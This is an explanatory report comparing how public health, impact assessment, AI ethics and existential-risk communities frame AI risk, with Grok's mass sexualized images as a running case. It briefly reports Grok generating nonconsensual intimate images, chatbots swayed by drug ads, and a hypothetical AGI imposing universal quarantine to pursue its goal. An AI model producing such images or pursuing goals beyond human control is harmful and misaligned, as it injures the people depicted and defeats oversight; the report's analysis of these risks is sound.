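# How Professional Communities Frame AI Risk, and Why They Differ

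## What the four communities are and what they disagree about

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people through how they use it, faults in its design and, in some forecasts, behavior that nobody can control. Four professional communities publish warnings about AI: public health professionals, impact assessors, AI ethics researchers and people who work on existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control). They disagree about what counts as a risk, which risks come first and who should act.

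Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, drew attention from several of these directions, and the four accounts below could all be true. In nine days around the start of 2026, Grok created and published at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women on the social network X, according to figures from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate cited in The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*. Health researchers look at what such images do to the people in them. For *There is nothing fake about the harm*, Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 Australian victims and 10 perpetrators of sexualized deepfake abuse in 2024, before the Grok images appeared, and reported anxiety, depression, shame and damaged family relationships. The European Commission, in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital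 Services Act* (2026), asked what an impact assessor might ask, whether X had properly assessed and reported the risks before it deployed Grok's features. Human Rights Watch, in *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026), blamed technology companies for reckless conduct and foreseeable harm, and AI ethics researchers put a similar weight on corporate responsibility. Andrea Miotti saw a problem of control. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, Miotti described Grok as a general-purpose system that its own creators cannot fully understand or control, and warned that the same problem will recur up to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

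### The four communities

Public health professionals study what raises or lowers illness in whole populations. They work in universities, hospitals and health agencies, and they advise health ministries and bodies such as the World Health Organization. They have long counted conditions outside medical care, such as income or air quality, as determinants of health, and they have recently added digital ones. They have only lately begun to study AI as a subject in its own right. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI now functions as a determinant of health, and that epidemiology, the study of how illness varies across populations, has protocols for air pollution and tobacco but none for AI.

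Impact assessors predict the effects of a project for whoever has the power to approve, change or refuse it. They work in consultancies, companies and public agencies. The profession dates from the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which made federal agencies study the environmental effects of major actions in advance. Assessors came to work on AI largely because of government rules. In 2019, Canada adopted a compulsory assessment for automated decisions in its federal departments, and the European Union's Digital Services Act, the law behind the Grok investigation, requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services.

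AI ethics grew out of studies of algorithmic bias, philosophy, and research on how technology and society shape each other, and became a distinct research field in the 2010s. Its two largest conferences, on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) and on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), both began in 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) counts 1,770 papers in the two conferences' proceedings up to July 2025. People in the field work in universities, civil society groups and technology companies. They advise regulators and legislators, and many publicly criticize AI companies.

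The existential risk community took shape earlier, in the 2000s. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a journalistic account of the field, starts with the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and with a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about a machine that harms humanity by pursuing the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips. For years most academics treated such concerns as fringe. Members now work in AI companies, in non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, and in a smaller number of university centers. Many of the non-profits depend on donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is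 also Transformer's main funder. The community also has access to governments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in *AI going rogue?* that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an influential voice on existential risk, became chair of one of the European Commission's working groups on an AI code of practice in October 2024.

Public health and impact assessment had methods, job titles and clients before they began working on AI, and their members tend to ask how AI fits the methods they already use for tobacco or dams. The AI ethics and existential risk communities formed largely around AI itself, so their members had to create their own venues, training and standards of evidence, and could design them around the dangers that already worried them.

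### Risk, hazard and the idea of a frame

This report distinguishes between hazard, exposure, harm and risk. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as an image generator that will digitally undress anyone in a photograph. Exposure is contact with the hazard. Harm is the resulting damage to health, rights, income or life. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity, for a given group over a given period. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the corresponding steps in safety engineering. Hazard identification finds cases where a system leads to unwanted outcomes, and risk analysis estimates how likely each one is.

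Exposure is the least obvious of the four when AI is the hazard. Parikh and colleagues separate personal exposure, which comes from choosing to use an AI tool, from ambient exposure, which reaches people whatever they choose. A person who has never opened a chatbot may still have an insurance claim settled by an algorithm, and a woman without a Grok account can still appear in one of its images. There are no exposure records for a catastrophe that has never happened, so anyone estimating its likelihood has to reason from the hazard.

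A risk frame is a community's working answer to what can go wrong, for whom, on what evidence, and who should act. Five questions make frames comparable, whether the case is an image generator or a companion chatbot:

1. Who or what suffers the harm? The answer may be a patient, a neighborhood, a group that already faces discrimination, or humanity as a whole.
2. Over what period? Some harms appear within days, some build up over years of use, and some lie in the future and would be permanent.
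3. On what evidence? Candidates include health data, predictions about a single project, audits and testimony, and arguments about systems that do not yet exist.
4. By what rule of priority? People may rank risks by the number affected, by severity, by injustice or by whether anyone can undo the damage.
5. Who must act? Duties may fall on users, developers, permit authorities, legislators or states acting together.

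Communities that agree on one question may still disagree on others. Flynn and colleagues use the language of public health when they treat sexual violence through technology as a determinant of mental wellbeing. In the same article, they trace this violence to gendered power, an explanation that many AI ethics researchers would share.

### Substantive and institutional differences

A substantive difference is a disagreement about facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values that would remain if both sides worked in the same institution. One example is the dispute over uncontrollable AI, which *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) calls arguably one of the root differences between the ethics and safety camps. One side expects that continued progress will eventually make it possible to build autonomous agents beyond human control, while the other thinks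 the probability of this is negligible for the foreseeable future.

An institutional difference comes from mandates, methods, venues, clients or funding, and would shrink if these changed. For example, European Commission officials ask whether the platform X submitted a risk report because the Digital Services Act requires one. If they were enforcing a law about compensation for victims, the same officials would count injuries.

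Many cases are mixed, because a method can shape what its users believe. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community whose social life and research reinforce each other through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's interviews suggest how this might happen. A researcher who forecasts human-level AI within two years sees little point in slow academic publication and posts findings on a forum instead. Most readers there share the forecast, so it meets less outside criticism than it would in a journal. The substantive belief and the institutional choice of venue therefore support each other. Johnson (2026) makes a related argument in *Measuring the Machine*, that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, shape what a model appears to be as well as measuring it. Beliefs formed in these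 ways can still be correct, and peer review does not rule out mistaken ones.

Three tests help tell the two kinds of difference apart. The first is whether the ranking still differs when the inputs are the same. The second is whether the frame changes when the institution does. The third is whether each side can name evidence that would change its mind.

Suppose two researchers accept the same invented figures. A hiring program will wrongly reject 10,000 applicants next year, most of them from a group that already faces discrimination. In the same year, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would kill one million people, so the expected loss is 1,000 deaths. A researcher who ranks risks by expected deaths puts the catastrophe first. A colleague who gives priority to people who are already worst off may put the hiring program first, and better forecasts would not by themselves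 resolve their disagreement. If their rankings had converged once they shared the figures, the disagreement would have been about the forecast. Bristow and colleagues expect a difference in values to remain. They find mainly utilitarian values in the safety camp's research agenda, which aims to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. In the ethics camp's agenda, they find egalitarian or prioritarian values, which put those who carry the heaviest burdens first. This is their interpretation of the two agendas, not the result of an experiment that held the probabilities equal.

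Researchers' institutional settings change often, as when they switch employers, a funder changes course or a new law takes effect. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that the company's review of papers before publication affected which projects people were willing to take on. This is evidence that an institution can change what its researchers produce, but not that it changes what they think. People also choose employers whose outlook they share, so someone who seems to frame AI risk differently after changing jobs may have started doing so before the move.

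The AI ethics and AI safety camps each accuse the other of falling short on evidence. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics from AI ethics object that the safety camp assigns probabilities to catastrophe without evidence. Häggström, a mathematician who openly places himself mostly on the safety side, answers in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024) that ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain where the arguments for it fail. A camp's disagreement is at least partly factual if it can say what would change its mind. Otherwise, it may be defending a value, a definition or its own standing. This test is hard to apply to forecasts of unprecedented events, because the decisive observation might come too late to be useful.

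### AI safety is wider than existential risk

Häggström characterizes AI safety by its focus on existential risk, as do many people inside and outside the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this kind of definition, which centers on catastrophic harm from future systems, the Catastrophic Conception. They defend a broader definition, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Work on bias and privacy then qualifies alongside work on rogue systems. The choice of definition affects whom policymakers consult as experts and how researchers set priorities. Even the broad definition leaves out some of AI ethics, because questions about who may legitimately hold power, or what justice requires for people whom AI has already harmed, go beyond reducing harm.

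Published research supports the wider view. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, selected by searching two large databases up to November 2023, adding influential papers through citations, and screening the results. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, the irregular data that make a model perform badly. Others covered poor monitoring, deliberate attacks on models, and unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error. The sample probably leans toward conventional engineering, because the search accepted any term beginning with "robust" and the review left out forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Even so, the review shows that a substantial body of safety research requires no belief in extinction scenarios.

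The terms also change meaning over time. The newsletter post *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* describes a researcher who claimed to do "alignment" and not "that crazy safety stuff", and says the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. It is clearest to use "AI safety" for the research field on preventing harmful behavior by AI systems, and "existential risk community" for the people who give priority to extinction or permanent loss of control. Many people belong to both, and some also do work that overlaps with AI ethics. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI combines the two fields in its name. In their larger study of 3,550 papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, although publication data also show evidence of a split.

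### Objections to "ethics versus safety"

Public argument usually reduces the four communities to two sides. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter gathered over 30,000 signatures. Other researchers trying to limit AI's harms attacked it for dwelling on speculative dangers and neglecting harms the industry was already causing.

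Bristow and colleagues object that the two-sided picture is a caricature. People disagree on many questions, including whether anyone can quantify intelligence, whether openly released models are dangerous and whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic. A person's view on one does not reliably predict their views on the others. The picture also leaves out security professionals, open source developers, people outside the rich countries and those who want AI to advance faster, and political loyalties cut across the supposed camps. Bristow and colleagues fear that the stereotype could become self-fulfilling, because once people sort into two groups, fewer of them will publicly agree with an opponent, and trust will decline. Their account of the mutual grievances rests heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, and they withhold some references because the subject is sensitive,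 so readers cannot check all of it. They acknowledge real differences in forecasts, values, academic culture and beliefs about how much control developers have.

The objection also applies to a division into four communities, if they are treated as groups that don't overlap. But using four communities corrects one distortion by making room for people who have no obvious place on a line from ethics to safety, such as an epidemiologist who follows the mental health of chatbot users for ten years, or an assessor who reviews an algorithm before a government department adopts it.

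Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of claims about AI, objects to calling the divide a schism. Bristow and colleagues cite Bender's July 2023 post, "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". A schism divides a group that was once united, and the history that Bristow and colleagues give supports Bender's objection. The ethics camp came from research on bias, critical theory and the social study of technology. The safety camp came from mid-twentieth-century problems of control and later from a community that set out to reduce existential risk. In many cases the two have had little substantive contact. If this history is right, talk of reconciliation wrongly assumes a shared past, and it becomes more plausible that at least some of the differences come from separate institutions.

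Bender's disagreement with the safety camp is also substantive, and it extends to the term "artificial intelligence" itself. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, existing or imminent. Anyone who accepts this will doubt that "AI risk" is a single thing for four communities to rank, and will ask in each case which system is doing harm and who is running it.

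## How public health treats AI as a cause of population harm

Epidemiologists investigate a suspected cause of illness by asking who was exposed to it, how much, and whether those people fell ill more often than others. Public health's answers to the five questions used to compare frames follow from this method. The harm falls on a population, often unevenly, and may take anything from weeks to decades to appear. The best evidence is a difference in rates of illness between people with more and less exposure. Public health gives priority to harms that reach many people or widen existing gaps in health. Governments and health agencies have the main duty to act, because an individual can do little about polluted air or an insurer's algorithm.

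### AI in health care and AI as a cause of illness

Much of what health professionals write about AI concerns their own tools. For *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health* (2025), Mahl, Schäfer and colleagues asked 54 experts from 27 countries how AI would change the way health authorities communicate in emergencies. About a third of the 34 who stayed for the second round put algorithmic bias among their top three concerns, and as many put data privacy there. The American Public Health Association's release *AJPH Highlights the Need for Stronger Governance for Ethical Implementation* (2026) summarizes an essay in which the physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten warn that health agencies' AI may discriminate against marginalized groups or be used to spy on them. They recommend equity impact assessments.

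So far, there are few published accounts of AI use in public health to criticize. *The Current Roles of AI in Public Health Practice* (Harrison, 2026) screened 5,400 records from 2020 to mid-2025 and found eight reports of AI in use in public health in rich countries, excluding disease outbreaks. Agencies may use AI without publishing anything about it.

Public health treats AI as a possible cause of illness, even among people who never see a doctor or use a chatbot. It can also apply this approach to faulty medical tools. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025) describes a commercial algorithm that affected over 200 million people in the US health system. The algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need. Because the system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, the algorithm underestimated how many Black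 patients needed extra help. A hospital can replace the faulty tool, and an epidemiologist can also treat it as an exposure and ask how much illness it caused.

### Exposure, incidence and attributable risk

Incidence is the number of new cases of an illness over a period, divided by the number of people at risk. Attributable risk is the incidence among exposed people minus the incidence among unexposed people. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 of a million teenagers use a companion chatbot every day. Within a year, 60 in 1,000 of them develop depression, compared with 50 in 1,000 of the others. The attributable risk is 10 per 1,000, which means 1,000 extra cases among the users. The million teenagers have 51,000 new cases, so chatbot use accounts for about 2% of them. If half the teenagers used the chatbot and the risk to each user stayed the same, the share would rise to about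 9%. A small added risk to each user can therefore mean many extra cases once a product becomes popular.

The arithmetic assumes that the chatbot caused the difference. Teenagers who are already becoming depressed may seek out chatbots, in which case some or all of the extra cases would have occurred anyway. Parikh and colleagues outline a study that tries to address this problem. Researchers would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 with no earlier diagnosis of depression for 12 months, record their chatbot use through surveys and app logs, and count new depressive episodes. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. Even then, the chatbot would change between measurements, and time spent with it would replace other activities that might have helped or harmed. Nobody has run this study yet. Most existing experiments test a single task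 over a short time, which Parikh and colleagues compare to studying diet by measuring one meal.

The distinction between ambient and personal exposure to AI comes from research on air pollution, where the concentration of pollutants in a city differs from what each resident breathes in. Researchers can study personal exposure by following individuals, and education may change it. To study ambient exposure, they have to compare places, or compare the same place before and after a rule changes, and only institutions can alter it. The two also interact, because one person's use of a platform changes what its algorithm shows to others. A chatbot adapts to each user, so two people who use it for the same number of hours receive different exposures. Standard epidemiological methods assume that neither happens.

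AI can also play a causal role other than the exposure being studied. In a study of social media and depression, the algorithm that selects posts may be a confounder, a factor that affects both what people see and how they feel. AI may also carry the effect of another cause, as when income determines who can pay for a better chatbot and so who gets better health information. Or it may strengthen or weaken the effect of another cause, as when a good diagnostic tool makes up for a doctor's inexperience. Parikh and colleagues describe these last two roles as conjectures.

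Public health has far less data on AI's harms than its concepts call for. Parikh and colleagues use a survey of 1,163 US adults, in which 57% used generative AI for some personal purpose and 17% used AI for health. Health use was 30% among Black adults and 16% among White adults, although the subgroups were small. No nationally representative survey links AI use to health outcomes, so nobody can yet calculate how much illness in the US population is attributable to AI.

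Public health also sorts remedies by when they act. Primary prevention stops a harm before it begins, secondary prevention catches it early, and tertiary prevention limits the damage in people who are already ill. For a companion chatbot, these could mean, respectively, restricting what it offers to children, detecting suicidal messages so the user can be referred to help, and treating people after a crisis.

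### What it means to call AI a determinant of health

A determinant of health can help or harm people. Parikh and colleagues stress that AI, unlike air pollution, can do both, and that moderate use might help where heavy use harms. They argue that AI deserves separate study because it produces new content, adapts to its user, affects many parts of life at once and changes with updates that users cannot see.

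Wagner, Doerr and Schmit (2024), in *AI Governance*, make the broader claim that AI is a structural determinant, because algorithms that decide on loans or select political content affect the wealth and power on which health depends. They also argue for caring about bias because racial discrimination has measurable effects on health. A policymaker can therefore weigh a biased algorithm's harm against a benefit such as more efficient hospital staffing. Many AI ethics researchers would object to the same algorithm even if it did not harm anyone's health.

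Calling AI a determinant of health does not show how large its effect is. Parikh and colleagues cite a review that identified 127 determinants of health that emerged or changed during the digital transformation, and a health ministry cannot decide where to spend its money based on a place on such a long list. The label does give researchers a reason to measure AI's effects, and health agencies a reason to take part in decisions that others now make without them. Wagner and colleagues cite a review of 638 voluntary AI frameworks, none of which focused on public health.

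### Studying AI companies as tobacco companies

Public health researchers also study the businesses behind harmful products. The term "commercial determinants of health" covers how companies' products and practices make people healthier or sicker. According to *Defining and conceptualising the commercial determinants of health* (2023), tobacco, ultra-processed food, fossil fuels and alcohol account for at least a third of global deaths. The UK's Association of Directors of Public Health (ADPH, 2026) describes a "playbook" of tactics that other industries adopted from tobacco. *Youth washing as a corporate social responsibility tactic of health-harming industries* lists tactics including public relations, interference with science, and products that look healthier but still do harm.

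In 2026, the medical journal BMJ published *Artificial intelligence as a new commercial determinant of health* by Bavli, Lexchin and colleagues. Earlier papers had already compared technology companies with tobacco companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compared how the two industries fund academic research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) asks readers to imagine that Big Tobacco had provided most of the funding for the world's largest health policy conference in 2019, and argues that AI companies have a similar hold on the research that regulators rely on.

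Recent work on health chatbots shows what this approach can detect. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 AI models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. A clearly labeled drug advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The test measured recommendations, not patients' health, so it identifies a way patients could be harmed but doesn't show that any were. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* (Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz, 2026) points out that two chatbots can give the same sound advice while only one offers one-click booking with an affiliated clinic. An evaluator who reads only the advice would miss this difference.

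In *The Playbook*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, Snowdon (2025) objects that health campaigners use nearly all the same tactics as industry when they want new laws, and that any industry would probably use them under similar pressure. If so, lobbying and research funding cannot by themselves show that a product is dangerous. That evidence has to come from health data, which tobacco researchers have in abundance and AI researchers mostly lack. In *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics*, Jafar (2024) reserves the term "market-driven epidemic" for cases where companies aggressively market products with proven harms, deny the harms and resist efforts to reduce them. Cigarettes meet that definition but AI as a whole does not, although a particular product, such as a companion chatbot for teenagers, might come to meet it.

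### Remedies that pull in different directions

Surveillance, in epidemiology, means the continuous collection of health data. Parikh and colleagues propose registries of AI exposure modeled on those for drug side effects, along with independent audits and laws that make companies share data. They say AI companies control the data needed to study their own products, a problem that drug and pollution researchers face to a lesser degree. Gilmore, Alebshehy and Bialous discuss how governments could monitor harmful industries as part of routine health surveillance, as tobacco researchers already do.

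Harm reduction favors a workable measure over an ideal one that may never arrive. Wagner and colleagues use this principle to argue for starting with soft law, meaning standards that are often voluntary. Standards can change along with the technology, whereas a statute soon goes out of date if its definitions are precise and leaves companies unsure of their duties if they are vague. Governments can later strengthen the standards by tying them to law, as US regulators do when they rely on the Joint Commission's accreditation of health care facilities. Research on commercial determinants gives a reason for caution. *Youth washing* attributes harmful industries' use of their playbook partly to gaps in strong government regulation, and an AI company could support voluntary standards to delay binding ones.

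Product regulation has already begun. *AI can be a transformative health tool. It can also cause harm*, by the epidemiologist Jay Varma, describes California's Senate Bill 243 of 2025, the first US state law on companion chatbots. The law requires operators to disclose that the user is talking to a machine, remind known minors of this periodically and have a protocol for suicidal messages. It also lets injured users sue. Varma doubts that disclosure will counteract a chatbot's emotional realism, and notes that operators may avoid asking users' ages to limit their duties.

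Precaution means acting before the proof is complete. Jafar's history of cigarettes, sugar and prescription opioids in the United States suggests that waiting can do harm. One to five decades passed between the first suspicion of harm and the time consumption began to fall, and much of that time was spent gathering evidence. But precaution also has drawbacks when a product does some good. *Emerging shadow health systems* cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Waiting to act could harm many of them if the advice is bad, as could a ban if the advice is mostly good.

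### Why incident counts do not measure risk

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that a simple count of reported incidents would mislead regulators who want to know whether AI is becoming more dangerous. The count depends on how much people use a system, how often that use leads to harm, and how likely anyone is to notice and report the harm. One source regulators might use is the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that draws mainly on media reports and held 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Its count could double because there were twice as many cars on the road, or twice as many journalists writing about them, with no change in safety.

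Health agencies faced a similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Case counts were late and incomplete, so agencies often made decisions by judging which phase an outbreak had reached. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for AI incidents.

| Phase | Pattern of incidents, relative to use |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | No recorded incidents, perhaps because nobody detected them |
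| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls |
| Endemic and unmitigated | A persistently high rate |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severity |
| Rare and mitigated | Infrequent, mild incidents under working controls |

They tested the idea on self-driving cars, because California requires companies that test them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues assigned each month a phase twice, once from the database and once from the state's records. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible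 excess:

(0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

Part of this poor result comes from how the test works. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in the first phase. The state recorded at least one collision every month, so none of its months fell in that phase. Those months could not match, and kappa could not have risen above about 0.4. The database also included Tesla cars under human supervision and a few incidents outside California. A smaller problem is that the study counts 85 months in a period that spans 74. Even so, someone with only the database would have learned very little about collisions in California.

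The number of incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall was too uncertain (p = 0.274) to show that the cars became safer. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to more driving rather than more dangerous driving. Drawing on their knowledge of the industry, they then read the incident reports themselves and picked out Waymo's arrival in California, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an accident in October 2023. They acknowledge that these events changed the amount of driving, not the risk per mile. They recommend that expert panels decide on phases, with statistics as one input.

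Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so Abraham and colleagues instead used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Across 296 incidents, they found a shift to a higher level in March 2022 that lasted 43 months. They also found that a diagnosis is of little use if nobody can act on it. Uber suspended all its self-driving operations after a fatal crash in 2018, but no company or regulator can recall deepfake software that anonymous users have copied thousands of times. Grok is closer to Uber's case because a single company runs it and regulators know whom to contact.

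### AI in the WHO's foresight documents

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs foresight exercises, in which experts consider plausible futures to help governments prepare. Tucker (2025), in *WHO and artificial intelligence*, analyzed all eight reports from these exercises between 2021 and 2024. Tucker separated "strong" narratives, which present AI as humanlike, superintelligent, an existential risk or a powerful force that policymakers must tame, from "weak" ones, which discuss a specific use in its setting. The reports contained 34 weak passages and three strong ones, and another 14 that described AI as enabling other innovations. The weak passages covered topics such as diagnosis, drug discovery and outbreak management, usually along with problems of poor data, bias or cost.

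None of the reports mentions superintelligence. Even the three strongest passages are mild. Two are the same sentence about "transformational opportunities but also risks" from several new technologies, and the third lists AI as part of a fourth industrial revolution.

Tucker argues that focusing on specific uses of AI supports the WHO's authority. Technology companies have gained influence in global health by making large promises about AI, and the WHO has little control over what they build. But it does influence which tools health systems adopt. In 2021, for example, a WHO toolkit lent legitimacy to AI-assisted screening for tuberculosis when few rules for such systems existed. Governments already look to the WHO for guidance on specific uses.

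The pattern is clearer than the motive behind it. Tucker coded the passages alone, two of the eight reports supply 30 of the 34 weak passages, and the negotiations behind the reports are not public. The exercises also filtered out applications that seemed unlikely or unimportant, and mostly looked five to ten years ahead, which would remove most talk of superintelligence whatever the WHO wanted. Apart from these institutional explanations, the experts may have thought extinction too improbable to mention. Comparing what the same people write outside the WHO would help to decide between these explanations.

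### Physicians against nuclear war as a model

A minority of health professionals treat advanced AI as a threat to human survival, and some come from the movement against nuclear weapons. Two leaders of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) co-wrote *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* (2023) with three others. Much of the paper makes an ordinary public health argument, which traces harm from AI through the manipulation of people, autonomous weapons and the loss of work. But the five writers also called for a halt to the development of self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI) until effective regulation exists, as the trade publication Healthcare Leader reported.

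Armitage explicitly models a proposed coalition on AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds people across many domains, on IPPNW, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for teaching the public what nuclear war would do to human health. Some of the dangers Armitage lists come from misuse, such as cyberattacks on hospitals or new biological weapons. Others come from systems that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended. For example, an AGI told to control infectious disease might impose universal quarantine. Armitage argues that doctors could explain these abstract risks as concrete health effects, and that they have public trust and international networks to help them do so.

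The analogy with nuclear war is weaker on evidence. Doctors who warned about nuclear war could describe the burns and radiation sickness of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and estimate how quickly another attack would overwhelm hospitals. Doctors have no comparable cases from AGI, and medical training gives little insight into whether people could keep control of such a system. Armitage relies on AI researchers and their forecasts for that question. Medical expertise is more useful for assessing biological weapons, because the risk depends partly on how a pathogen would spread and what could stop it.

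Varma, who has led outbreak responses on three continents, still worries most about viruses that pass naturally from animals to people, but thinks an engineered pathogen could be far worse than COVID-19. Varma considers the probability of an extinction-level event from AI low today but above zero, and does not use it to calculate an expected loss, as many in the existential risk community would. Varma finds suicide among chatbot users more pressing because cases have already reached the courts. Health agencies have always had to prepare for rare disasters while dealing with everyday illness, and Varma wants them to do the same with AI.

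## How impact assessors examine AI before it is approved

Impact assessors study a project while somebody can still change or refuse it, whereas epidemiologists usually have to wait until people have used a product to measure its effects. The assessors' answers to the five comparison questions follow from this timing. They look for harm to the people and places that one project will affect, such as applicants for a benefit. They normally consider the life of the project, or longer if the damage would outlast it. Their evidence consists of predictions based on present conditions, similar projects and testimony from people the project may affect. They rank effects by significance, a judgment that includes how large an effect is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. The organization that wants the project has to study its effects and reduce them, and an official or public authority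 decides whether it goes ahead.

### From environmental permits to algorithms

The profession began with the US National Environmental Policy Act, which required federal agencies to publicly describe the effects of a project, such as a highway or dam, and the alternatives to it before building it. Agencies could still build a harmful project, but citizens who found the study inadequate could sue. Other countries copied the procedure, and from the 1990s governments adapted it to personal data. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required an assessment before any high-risk use of such data. Companies also began to assess their effects on human rights, especially after the United Nations endorsed its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011.

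In April 2018, the AI Now Institute, then a research group at New York University, applied impact assessment to government software in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, by Reisman, Schultz, Crawford and Whittaker. The paper proposed that public agencies list their automated decision systems, assess each one for unfairness, publish the results before buying any new system, and invite public comment. Outside researchers would have access to the systems, and people could challenge decisions that harmed them. Canada's compulsory assessment took effect a year later.

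### The steps of an assessment

Suppose a government department wants software that selects benefit claims for fraud checks. The first step, screening, is to decide whether the project needs an assessment. It probably would, because the software can hold up someone's income, whereas software that reorders office supplies would not. The next step, scoping, is to decide which people and effects to study, over what period, and compared with what. The comparison matters because staff already choose claims to check, and they make mistakes too. Assessors then predict what would change, perhaps by running the software on last year's claims and counting the honest claimants it flags.

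If the software would flag 500 more honest people a year than the staff do, assessors have to judge whether that is significant. This depends on the consequences as well as the number, because a two-day delay is much less serious than an eviction. Assessors then consider mitigation, and generally prefer to avoid a harm, then to reduce it, and only then to compensate for what is left. The department might remove a data field that stands in for ethnicity, or have a person review every flagged claim before any payment stops.

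Consultation brings in claimants, their representatives and outside experts. It is most useful early, when it can still change the scope, but organizations often leave it until they have a draft. Someone with authority then approves the project, refuses it or attaches conditions. Finally, monitoring compares the predictions with what happens. This matters more for software than for a bridge, because an update or a new group of claimants can make the original assessment wrong.

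### Four ways to define and score risk

Four current instruments apply this procedure to AI. Canada uses a scored questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The EU AI Act contains a fundamental rights assessment, whose text is in the European Commission's *Article 27*. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, developed HUDERIA, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The fourth instrument, ISO/IEC 42005:2025, comes from two international standards bodies.

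| Instrument | Legal position in December 2026 | Who assesses | How it rates risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's tool | Compulsory for federal departments | The official in charge of the program | Points, converted into four levels |
| Article 27 | Law, but the duty starts on December 2, 2027 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some credit and insurance businesses | A written description, with no score |
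| HUDERIA | Voluntary guidance | Any body that adopts it | Severity and probability |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | Voluntary standard | Any organization | No fixed scale |

Canada's tool covers effects of many kinds, including on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, but it applies only to systems that make or support administrative decisions about the government's clients. The Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2019), as amended in 2023, holds one official responsible, normally an assistant deputy minister, who must publish the assessment results before the system goes into use. Duties increase with the impact level. Outside experts must review any project above the lowest level, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

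Article 27 defines risk as harm to the fundamental rights of particular groups. The deployer (the organization that uses the system) has to describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, which groups the system may affect, the specific risks to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs. It then notifies a market surveillance authority of the results, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for that authority's approval.

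The duty was due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The regulation also lets deployers reuse parts of their data protection assessments. The Commission planned to provide a template during 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

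The same regulation uses a ban to address images like those Grok produced. Since December 2, 2026, companies may not offer an AI system in the EU that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if that is the system's purpose or a foreseeable result that the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent. EU legislators had already decided that these harms were unacceptable, whereas an assessment leaves open whether a project's remaining harms are acceptable.

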